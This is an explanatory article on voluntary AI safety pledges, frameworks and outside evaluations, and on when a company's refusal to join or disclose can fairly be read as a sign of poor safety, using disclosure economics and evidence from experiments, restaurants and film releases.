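# When opting out of voluntary AI safety practices is read as a sign of guilt

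## Which AI safety practices are voluntary, and what counts as opting out

A voluntary AI safety practice is a pledge, disclosure or outside evaluation that no law requires. Since 2023, governments and researchers have asked developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to adopt a growing number of these practices. A company opts out when it refuses or ignores a practice open to it, joins only in part, or leaves. Once most of the industry has joined, outsiders may suspect that a holdout, a company that still stays out, has something to hide. Meta was the last holdout in the United States in June 2026.

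Whether a practice is voluntary depends on the place and the year. In September 2026, President Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI safety and Congress was at an impasse, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Some companies are therefore now legally required to do some of what they once did by choice.

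### Pledges, disclosures and outside evaluations

A pledge is a public promise about future conduct. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises to the Biden administration, which are listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to work toward sharing information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on significant new models, research societal risks such as discrimination, and develop AI systems that help with problems like cancer and climate change. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration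 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reports that eight more companies, among them Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September.

Where the 2023 promises concern particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The wording leaves it unclear whether that frontier is fixed at July 2023 or moves with each release. If it moves, a company whose models always trail the best ones has promised very little. The companies intended the promises to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Some of the promises involved oversight by third parties, but the companies did not specify who would audit them or hold them to account, as the Associated Press pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with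 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS News, 2023).

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are narrower and more demanding. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including most of the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring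 its risk back under the threshold.

That last promise is the strongest in either text, but how strict it is depends on thresholds that each company defines for itself, with input from governments and other "trusted actors". A signatory may also change its approach as the science develops, if it publishes its reasons, and it may withhold information whose release would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

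The most recent American pledge is a White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, independent audits and review by a board committee. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

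Unlike pledges, which are promises, disclosures provide information. A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies a particular model. The 2023 White House commitments describe its contents fairly well: the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A frontier safety framework is a standing policy in which the company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

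METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published its first version that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which is updated periodically. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development. Anthropic, for example, set a threshold that requires stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

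A safety framework is no longer optional for large developers in California. Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires them to write, publish and comply with one. Companies must disclose the evidence behind their risk management, but the state leaves its design to them, so they still have a good deal of choice about how strict to make the framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the research centre GovAI, examines this approach.

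In an outside evaluation, people from outside the company test its model. In the standard American example, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release and work with the companies on how to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. NIST did not announce any power to delay a release.

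The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). California may eventually require outside testing. In November 2026 the state's government published recommendations for mandatory baseline standards and independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, and federal testing still depends on the companies' consent.

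### Five ways of opting out

A company can opt out of a voluntary safety practice by refusing openly, never answering, joining only in part, joining but not doing what it agreed to do, or leaving. Some of these are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

Opting out is easiest to observe when a company announces that it will not sign, publish or submit to testing. Critics can then examine any reason it gives.

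Silence is harder to interpret, because outsiders see only that a name is missing from a list. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting of September 2026 but did not sign the accord. A missing signature could mean that a company refused, was still deciding, or had not been asked to sign. For outside evaluations, even the terms may be secret. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the terms, outsiders cannot judge what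 a company that stays out has turned down.

It takes some reading to tell when a company has only partly opted in. METR notes in its index of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that IBM, a Seoul signatory, summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The content also varies among the twelve companies that METR credits with a framework. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, and METR lists no capability thresholds in it. Counting documents would therefore put Cohere level with Anthropic, although the two differ on whether they have a plan for a model that could help build a weapon.

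When a company joins a voluntary commitment and doesn't keep it, how easily outsiders can tell depends on what it promised. The Seoul signatories promised a public document by a known date, so anyone can look for it, and METR listed six that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. A signatory might reply that it has nothing to report on, since the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It is harder for outsiders to check whether a company has given testers access. At the Bletchley summit of 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. The public learned from a Politico report in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

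The 2026 accord combines both situations. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 but have set no date by which the auditors must finish. Outsiders will be able to check in the new year whether the signatories have hired one, but an audit could go on for years without missing a deadline.

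A company can opt out of a voluntary commitment openly. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and officially dropped the promise in early 2025, as the policy writer Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. A company can also opt out by revising its own policy until little of the original promise remains. An independent review in July 2026 concluded that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). But a revision alone doesn't show that a company has backed away. METR's *Published company policies* archives nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and the Seoul signatories expected to revise their approaches. Determining whether a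 new version is looser or stricter requires comparing it with the old one line by line.

People can only be suspicious of conduct they notice. A company that publicly refuses to sign a voluntary commitment therefore risks more suspicion than one that signs and then keeps testers waiting, even if their models are equally dangerous.

### Evidence of danger and moral blame

People who treat opting out as a sign of guilt may mean that the company is probably less safe than its peers. That inference holds only if careless companies opt out more often than careful ones. If careful companies opt out just as often, perhaps because their lawyers dislike vague wording, opting out is not evidence about safety. The inference does not depend on whether the company deserves blame.

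They may also mean that the company has done wrong. The language around the pledges encourages this reading. In 2023 the White House wrote that companies have a "duty" to make sure their products are safe before release, and described the voluntary commitments as a first step toward living up to that responsibility. Refusing to sign therefore looks like refusing the duty, although a company could accept the duty and still think the pledge is a poor way to meet it. Trump's phrase "morally binding" is narrower, since it applies to companies that gave their word, and a company that never signed hasn't broken a promise.

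The two judgements often differ. A small developer without the staff to write a framework may well be less safe than its larger rivals, but few people would call it guilty. A careful company that leaves its competitors to build common standards might deserve some blame while posing no unusual danger. Some refusals may warrant neither judgement. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that staff at the government's testing centre had been reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News. Those concerns could make a company hesitate over testing even if it had nothing to hide.

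Suspicion matters because it gives companies a reason not to opt out. Wildeford describes the competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them would benefit if everyone took care, but a company that cuts corners while the others do not can move faster and spend less. Public outrage and the threat of government action discourage cutting corners, as long as governments and the public keep watching. *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a 2024 article by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is less hopeful. It argues that companies can violate voluntary commitments without serious repercussions and that the pursuit of profit will weaken good intentions. A reader commented that this was too simple, since a company that abandons a public commitment looks hypocritical to regulators and its own employees.

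Both sides of that exchange discuss companies that have already joined. Pressure on holdouts comes earlier, when the easiest response may be to sign and change nothing else. Hollow compliance means joining a practice, or meeting its letter, without changing the conduct it was meant to change. If refusing damages a company's reputation and hollow compliance has almost no downside, more companies will sign, but their models may be no safer. If outsiders can check what companies do after signing, the same pressure could lead to earlier access for testers and to thresholds that actually stop a release.

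## Why silence is read as bad news

When a company won't publish its safety results, people often conclude that the results are bad. Economists have studied closely when this adverse inference is sound, and they call the process behind it unravelling. The companies with the best results disclose first. Outsiders then think less of those still silent, so the next best disclose to escape that judgement, and this continues until only the worst are silent. The standard references are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*.

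### How the argument works

In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and buyers know that he knows. He can't lie on the label, but he can leave it blank or write something vague. Buyers who see a blank label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should read "at least six" as exactly six. Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits the label, the seller does best to write the true number. Likewise, if an AI lab reports that its model refused at least 60 per cent of dangerous requests, readers should assume that it refused exactly 60 per cent.

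Suppose five AI labs have models that score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test. Outsiders know the five scores but not which lab got which. Each lab wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible, and it can publish its true score or stay silent.

If all five stay silent, outsiders credit each with the average, 50. The lab with 90 loses most from this, so it publishes. The four silent labs now average 40, which gives the labs with 70 and 50 a reason to publish too. That leaves 30 and 10, with an average of 20, so the lab with 30 publishes. Outsiders can now work out that the last silent lab scored 10. (The lab with 70 would have gained by publishing at the very start, but the order makes no difference to who is left.)

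The labs in the middle and near the bottom show how a voluntary practice becomes hard to refuse. The lab with 50 had nothing to gain from publishing while every lab was silent, but it publishes once a better lab has done so, because that lowers the average of the labs still silent. The lab with 30 ends up 20 points worse off than when nobody published, but it still publishes because outsiders would otherwise take it for a 10.

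Milgrom proves a general version. A salesman can conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them. He could always reveal everything, so when he chooses to reveal less, the buyer's estimate must be at least as high as the full facts would justify. But a rational buyer understands the salesman's motives, so her estimates are correct on average. Estimates that are never too low and are correct on average can't be too high. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealing facts, and the buyer learns everything relevant to her decision. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

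Grossman asked whether the law should require sellers to disclose as well as forbid them to lie. If his assumptions hold, it need not, because sceptical buyers already give sellers enough reason to disclose. For AI, this would mean that governments could leave safety disclosures voluntary and punish only false ones, and that the last company to stay silent would be the least safe.

### What the argument assumes

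Those conclusions depend on five assumptions:

- The information exists. Each lab has run the test and has a score.
- Outsiders know that it exists.
- Outsiders can verify whatever a lab publishes.
- Publishing is free.
- Outsiders draw the inference, and labs expect them to.

Without verification, the lab with 10 could announce a 90. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A benchmark score that outsiders can reproduce is more like the diamond's weight. A safety pledge is even harder to check than the doctor's claim because it concerns future conduct.

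Milgrom points out that his buyer must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Otherwise a salesman could reveal the good facts, withhold the bad ones and still seem candid. He also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a lab has run fifty comparable evaluations and its system card covers ten. A sceptical reader who knew about all fifty would assume that none of the other forty came out better than the weakest of the ten, but a reader who didn't know about the forty would have no reason to be suspicious.

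Experiments can test whether outsiders really draw this inference. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found that people in the laboratory were too trusting of silence. Each model below still assumes that outsiders reason well, but changes one of the other assumptions.

### When disclosure costs something

In Verrecchia's 1983 model, a company incurs a cost when it discloses information. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out a simple version of the model. The cost can be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or the harm from giving it to competitors. An AI lab might have to pay outside evaluators, delay a release while they work, and reveal methods that rivals could copy.

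Let each lab's quality be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and let c be the cost of disclosure in the same units. A lab of quality q that discloses ends up with q − c. A lab that stays silent gets the average quality of all silent labs. Better labs gain more from disclosing, so there must be a threshold T above which labs disclose and below which they don't. The silent labs then lie between 0 and T, and their average is T/2. A lab exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

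T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c.

If disclosure is free (c = 0), every lab discloses, as in the original argument. If c is 0.1, the bottom fifth of labs stay silent. Once c reaches 0.5, even the best lab gains nothing by disclosing, and outsiders can infer nothing from silence.

The average quality of the silent labs is T/2, which equals c. So the more expensive it is to disclose, the better outsiders should think of a lab that doesn't. Suppose an evaluation costs a large developer 0.05 on this scale and a small one 0.3, because the small one has fewer staff and less money. If outsiders know these costs, they should estimate the quality of a silent large developer at 0.05 and of a silent small one at 0.3. But outsiders usually have to take a company's word for what disclosure would cost it, and a company with bad results has an incentive to exaggerate.

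Disclosure costs also protect the worst labs. With a disclosure cost of 15 points in the five-lab example, the labs with 90, 70 and 50 still publish, but the process stops there. Publishing would leave the lab with 30 with only 15, while silence gives it 20, the average of 30 and 10. The lab with 10 also gets 20, twice what it deserves.

Jin and colleagues mention research on companies that hold back good news because disclosing it now would make later silence harder to explain. An AI lab that publishes full results for one model invites questions if it releases the next model without them. They also mention a model in which the risk of litigation keeps drug companies quiet about potential health risks, and this may reduce disclosure of good news as well. A lab's lawyers could similarly advise silence whether its results are good or bad.

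Competition can weaken or strengthen the incentive to disclose. In the product-market models that Smith reviews, the effect depends on how rivals respond to a company's good news. If the news discourages them, the company has another reason to disclose, and unravelling goes ahead. If it helps them, for example by revealing strong demand that they could also serve, disclosure tends to break down. A lab would therefore be more willing to publish a good safety score than the technique behind it.

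Smith also helps explain why an industry might resist a practice that its best members would adopt anyway. Because outsiders' estimates are correct on average, disclosure raises their opinion of some companies and lowers their opinion of others without raising the average, and the companies that disclose also pay the cost, c. Companies that don't yet know their own results would therefore prefer to commit to never disclosing. Society may still gain from disclosure, since the public or competitors might use the information. Standard reporting formats or subsidised testing would lower c, so fewer labs could plausibly blame their silence on the expense.

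In this model, though, the lab already knows its quality and pays only to reveal it. If a lab would have to pay for a test to learn its quality and has no idea how the test would go, outsiders can't infer anything about the score from its refusal to pay.

### When outsiders can't tell whether the lab has run the test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. He argued that outsiders can't be sure a silent manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Jung and Kwon studied the same problem in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Investors in their model can't tell whether a silent manager has no information or is hiding bad news, so some managers disclose and others don't.

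Keep the scale from 0 to 1, make disclosure free again, and let p be the probability that a lab has a test result. Labs without a result must stay silent. Labs with a result disclose it if it is above a threshold T. The silent group therefore contains two kinds of lab. A share 1 − p of all labs have no result, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share pT have a result below the threshold, and their average quality is T/2. The average for the whole silent group is

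[(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] / [(1 − p) + pT].

A lab exactly at the threshold must do equally well by disclosing, so this average has to equal T. Multiplying out gives

pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is

T = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

When p is 0.75, T is 1/3. Out of 100 labs, 25 have no result and stay silent. Of the 75 that have one, the 25 that scored below 1/3 also stay silent, and the other 50 disclose. Half of the silent labs therefore have no result to disclose.

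Outsiders can't tell untested labs from labs hiding a bad result, so they rate every silent lab at 1/3. That is too low for the untested labs, which average 1/2, and twice the 1/6 average of those hiding a bad result. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, describes this as investors giving silence some "benefit of doubt", which managers with bad news exploit. The adverse inference is still correct on average, because silent labs are on average worse than typical ones, but it is much weaker than in the original argument, where silence meant the worst possible score.

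As outsiders become more certain that the lab has a result, they give its silence less benefit of the doubt. At p = 0.99 the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, and at p = 1 it is zero. Publishing a frontier safety framework should therefore make a company's later silence look worse. If a company has committed to testing whether each major model can help with biological weapons and then releases one without publishing results, outsiders can be fairly sure that results exist. They can be less sure about a company without a framework, so a developer with something to hide might prefer to keep its testing plans vague.

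Timing also affects how outsiders read silence. Jiang points out that managers are more likely to disclose bad news shortly before an earnings announcement, when investors expect them to have the figures. Silence about an AI model means little during training, when the lab may not have finished its tests, but is harder to excuse months after release. The benefit of the doubt a silent company gets also depends on what outsiders expect of an average company. Jiang notes that bad news from a company's peers makes it more likely to reveal its own. A serious accident at one AI lab could therefore push others to publish mediocre results they would otherwise have withheld.

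The model's weakest assumption, when applied to AI safety, is that labs lack test results by accident. A lab decides whether to test its models. Jin and colleagues cite 1985 work by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. If careless labs are more likely to skip the test, untested labs are worse than average and deserve less benefit of the doubt. Suppose that untested labs have an average quality of 0.3 instead of 0.5, with p still at 0.75 and the scores of tested labs still spread evenly. The threshold falls from 0.33 to about 0.22. "We haven't run the test" is then a poor defence, even when it is true. The lab can run the test and publish the result, if it can afford to. It could also let an outside evaluator confirm that it never ran the test, although this would only show that it wasn't hiding a score.

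### Why good companies sometimes stay silent

So far, the silent labs have either had worse results than the labs that disclosed or had no results at all. Economists have also built models in which some of the best companies stay silent even though they have good news. These models matter because an outsider who assumes that only the worst labs refuse to disclose could condemn one of the best.

A company may stay silent to show that it is confident enough not to prove itself, which is called countersignalling. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) analysed this for signals that take money or effort to send. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) shows that something similar can happen when disclosure is free and truthful. Unlike the usual models, it assumes that the audience has some information of its own and that the company can reveal only that it has passed some standard, not its exact quality.

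Their example is a university instructor deciding whether to mention her PhD. Instructors' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone above 1/3 has a PhD. If students knew nothing else about her, she should mention it, because PhD holders average 2/3, while students would assume 1/2 for an instructor they know nothing about.

Now suppose that each student also forms an impression of the instructor during the course, and that an instructor of quality q makes a good impression with probability q. If nobody mentions a PhD, students estimate an instructor's quality at 2/3 after a good impression and 1/3 after a bad one. The best instructor can expect an estimate of 2/3, but the weakest PhD holder, at q = 1/3, can expect only 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. She therefore has the most to gain from mentioning her degree. Students who understand this will assume that anyone who unexpectedly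 mentions a PhD is the weakest kind of PhD holder, and will estimate her quality at 1/3. Since 1/3 is less than 4/9, even she doesn't mention her degree.

Everyone in this example makes the same choice, which economists call pooling, so students can't infer from silence who has a PhD. But if students instead expect PhD holders to mention their degrees, the holders will do so and silence will again look bad. Whether a choice looks suspicious can therefore depend on what the audience expects. Harbaugh and To also looked at voicemail greetings and course syllabi in the economics departments of California's two public university systems. Professors used their titles less often in departments with doctoral programmes, where a PhD is less remarkable.

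For AI companies, countersignalling is most plausible when the practice is easy to join and the company already has a good reputation. A lab known for careful work might reasonably think that signing an undemanding pledge would group it with mediocre signatories. A lab with a poor reputation, or none, can't make that argument. The argument also becomes weaker once outsiders expect every serious company to sign.

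In Harbaugh and To's model, demanding standards are less likely to produce silence, and sufficiently fine and accurate grades bring back full disclosure. Whether a company has a safety framework is a coarse measure, so a detailed score would give the better companies more reason to publish. If disclosure were mandatory or made by a third party, good companies also wouldn't have to worry about looking too eager. Harbaugh and To mention Los Angeles, which in 1998 began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades, even those with an A.

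Good outside information can also cause "reverse unravelling", a term from *Inside and outside information* (Quigley and Walther, 2017). The paper considers a bank in a financial crisis, whose investors will withdraw their money unless they believe its assets are worth enough. The bank can prove what its assets are worth, at a cost smaller than the benefit of preventing a run. With no other source of information, every sound bank does so, and investors withdraw from the banks that stay silent. The paper then adds a regulator that will publish stress test results, and banks must decide whether to disclose before they know those results.

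The strongest banks expect to do well in the stress test, so they avoid the cost of disclosure. If avoiding a run is worth 1 and disclosing costs 0.1, a bank with a 95 per cent chance of reassuring investors through the test alone does better by staying silent, which gives it 0.95 on average instead of 0.9. A bank with an 80 per cent chance discloses. But because the silent group includes the strongest banks, investors think more highly of silent banks and will accept a weaker test result from them. The second bank's chance of avoiding a run without disclosing might then rise to 92 per cent, so it stays silent too. This improves investors' view of silent banks again, and the process repeats. Quigley and Walther show that a small improvement in outside information can cause a sudden, large drop in what banks disclose, and can even leave investors less well informed overall.

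An AI lab might likewise publish less about its own tests if it expected an independent evaluator to publish a favourable report. But this reasoning applies only if the lab can't control the outside information. Before a model's release, evaluators in the United States generally need the developer's consent to test it, so a lab that refuses both to disclose and to be tested can't be relying on their verdict. The reasoning is more plausible after release, when anyone with access to the model can test it. Even then, Quigley and Walther acknowledge that the best labs have more reason to disclose if they can wait for the outside verdict and then respond to it.

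Finally, companies may stay silent because they don't know what their audience wants. *Silence is Safest*, by Philip Bond and Yao Zeng on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a company that is selling securities and knows how variable its cash flows are, but not whether its investors like or dislike variability. If it reveals that its cash flows are extremely variable or extremely steady, it will get either a very good price or a very bad one. If it says nothing, investors correctly infer that it is at one of the extremes, but they don't know which, so they offer a price based on a mixture of the two. That price depends less on which kind of investor the company faces. Companies in the middle disclose, since they risk little by doing so.

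This result requires the company to be both uncertain about its audience and averse to risk. If it cared only about the average price, outsiders could still rank companies by how much each stood to gain from disclosure, and unravelling would proceed as usual.

AI companies have audiences with conflicting preferences. A regulator might welcome evidence that a model refuses a wide range of dangerous requests, while a business customer might worry that it would refuse legitimate ones too. A lab that doesn't know which audience will decide its future could keep quiet about its safeguards because they are very strict or because they are very loose. An outsider who always takes silence as a sign of loose safeguards would misjudge the strict labs that stay quiet. This applies only to information that audiences would judge differently. Hardly anyone wants a model that leaks its users' passwords,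 so a lab can't cite divided opinion as a reason to withhold its results on password leaks.

Bond and Zeng cite two studies that fit their prediction. Luca and Smith found in 2015 that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Bederson and colleagues found in 2017 that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't disclose them, while those with somewhat lower ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. Both findings count against the view that only the worst performers stay silent, but they don't establish that uncertainty about the audience's preferences is why top performers do. Few diners want a dirtier restaurant, and countersignalling would explain the silence of the cleanest ones at least as well.

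## Do people in fact punish silence?

People think less of those who stay silent, but they are usually too generous when they estimate what a silent person or company is hiding. They can be much harsher when they judge the character of someone who refused to answer a direct question.

### A game built to produce unravelling

Jin and colleagues tested the inference with a game that met every condition for unravelling. In each of 45 rounds, a computer randomly paired the participants as sender and receiver. It showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or skip, but couldn't lie, and reporting was free. The receiver knew these rules and guessed the number to the nearest half. Neither learned the outcome of the round.

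The receiver earned 110 − 20|s − g|^1.4 points and the sender earned 110 − 20(5 − g)^1.4, where s is the secret number and g is the receiver's guess. Receivers therefore earned the most by guessing accurately, and senders earned the most when receivers guessed high. With full unravelling, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender stayed silent.

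In this version, 120 people took part at Harvard Business School and 212 at New York University (NYU). The online appendix to the article that Jin and colleagues published in 2021 shows how often senders reported each number:

| Secret number | Reported at Harvard | Reported at NYU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 86% |
| 4 | 93% | 98% |
| 5 | 93% | 97% |

The numbers that senders withheld averaged 1.80 at Harvard and 1.63 at NYU. Receivers' guesses averaged 2.28 and 2.08, nearly half a point too high in both places. But a receiver who learned nothing from silence would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. So receivers did lower their guesses when senders stayed silent, by about 60 per cent of the correct amount at Harvard and 67 per cent at NYU.

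That shortfall stopped the unravelling near the bottom. A sender with a 2 who stayed silent could expect a guess slightly above 2, and so gained nothing by reporting. In the earlier example of five AI labs with scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, outsiders making the same mistake would guess that a silent lab had scored a little over 30. The three best labs would still publish, but the lab with 30 would no longer have a reason to.

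Receivers differed a great deal in their guesses about silent senders. At NYU, after the first five rounds, 20 per cent of these guesses were 1 and 25 per cent were 1.5, the most profitable guess. Another 18 per cent were 3, as if silence meant nothing. A guess of 3 cost the receiver about 26 points on average, worth only 13 cents, so some people may not have tried very hard. But receivers spent about as long on a guess of 3 as on any other.

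Receivers mostly understood what senders were doing. When Jin and colleagues asked the Harvard participants how often senders had reported each number, their answers were roughly right. Those answers implied that the withheld numbers were about 0.35 lower than the participants had typically guessed. At NYU, 38 people guessed numbers that they themselves had withheld in earlier rounds, and their guesses were still 0.34 too high on average. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, which builds on this work, explains that the task is hard because receivers have to imagine each number the sender might have and what the sender would do with it. Someone could therefore know that AI labs publish good results and withhold bad ones, and still rate a silent lab close to average.

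Jin and colleagues approximated a large company, which people might distrust more than a fellow student, by having 34 participants play against a computer. They told the participants that the computer would report a number whenever this maximised its earnings. The typical guess about a withheld number was only 0.10 lower than in play against a fellow student, a difference that could easily be chance.

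Feedback had a much larger effect. In another version at NYU, 34 people learned the secret number, the guess and the payoffs after every round. By the last ten rounds, 82 per cent of guesses about silent senders were 1, and the average guess was 1.23. Senders responded by reporting every 3, 4 and 5, and 85 per cent of the 2s.

Less detailed information helped less reliably. Telling participants the average of all the reported numbers didn't improve their guesses. In their 2015 draft, Jin and colleagues also gave participants a table of how often senders had reported and withheld each number, and the share of 2s that senders reported then rose from 46 to 74 per cent. They dropped this claim from the abstract of the 2021 article, where they mention only repeated feedback. A public tally of which AI companies disclose may therefore not be enough to correct people's judgement.

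### Salad dressing, restaurants and films

Salad dressing sales provide evidence from people spending their own money. Until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required nutrition labels on most food in the United States, manufacturers could decide whether to use them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the change. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings didn't. This only partly fits the unravelling argument, because the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat. Once labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

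Shoppers evidently hadn't assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle. If they had, a label confirming it would not have reduced sales. But the drop in sales doesn't prove that they underestimated the average fat content of unlabelled dressings. Even shoppers who estimated it correctly would have bought less of the fattiest dressings after reading the labels. Under voluntary labelling, the fattiest dressings benefited because shoppers couldn't tell them from less fatty unlabelled ones. The worst labs benefit in the same way when disclosure is burdensome, because some better labs also stay silent.

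The evidence from restaurant hygiene is similar, although researchers disagree about part of it. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that after Los Angeles made restaurants display their hygiene grades, inspection scores rose, customers' choices became more responsive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. Restaurants already knew their inspection results before the change. If diners had been able to infer those results from what restaurants didn't advertise, the posted grades would have told them little and shouldn't have affected their choices much.

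The health benefit is much less certain. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) rechecked the reported 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions using more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report, and found that the evidence did not support it. Better-informed customers are therefore not proof of safer food, and the same caution applies to safety disclosures by AI companies.

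Silence can be observed more directly in Maricopa County, Arizona, which made its restaurant grade cards voluntary in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58 per cent of later inspections led to a grade appearing online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post them, but the very best were also reluctant, which Bederson and colleagues attributed to countersignalling. Whatever the reason, a restaurant would be unlikely to withhold an A if its customers took a missing grade for a D. This evidence is still indirect, because it comes from what restaurants did rather than what diners thought.

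The most detailed market evidence comes from films. Studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they withhold it, which is called a cold opening. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) covers all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009, including 163 that opened cold. Critics later ranked the cold-opened films about 32 percentile points below the others on average, so the absence of early reviews was a strong sign that a film was worse.

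Filmgoers seem not to have inferred that films withheld from critics were likely to be worse. Brown and colleagues compared films' takings after allowing for critics' and audiences' ratings, budget, advertising, number of cinemas, stars, genre and other factors. Cold-opened films, which critics had not reviewed in advance, earned roughly 20 to 30 per cent more in the United States than similar films that they had. Audiences also rated cold-opened films lower than critics' scores would predict, which suggests that people had expected something better. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) estimates the premium at 10 to 30 per cent.

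These figures don't establish that withholding a film from critics raises its revenue, as Brown and colleagues warn. Studios choose which films to withhold, and they withhold a disproportionate number of horror and suspense films, whose fans may not care about reviews. Studios might also pick films they expect to sell well however bad the reviews are. Such selection could explain the extra revenue, but it explains the audiences' disappointment less well. An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found no premium abroad or in DVD sales. Reviews were usually available by the time films reached those markets, so this fits the idea that audiences overrate a film only while they lack reviews.

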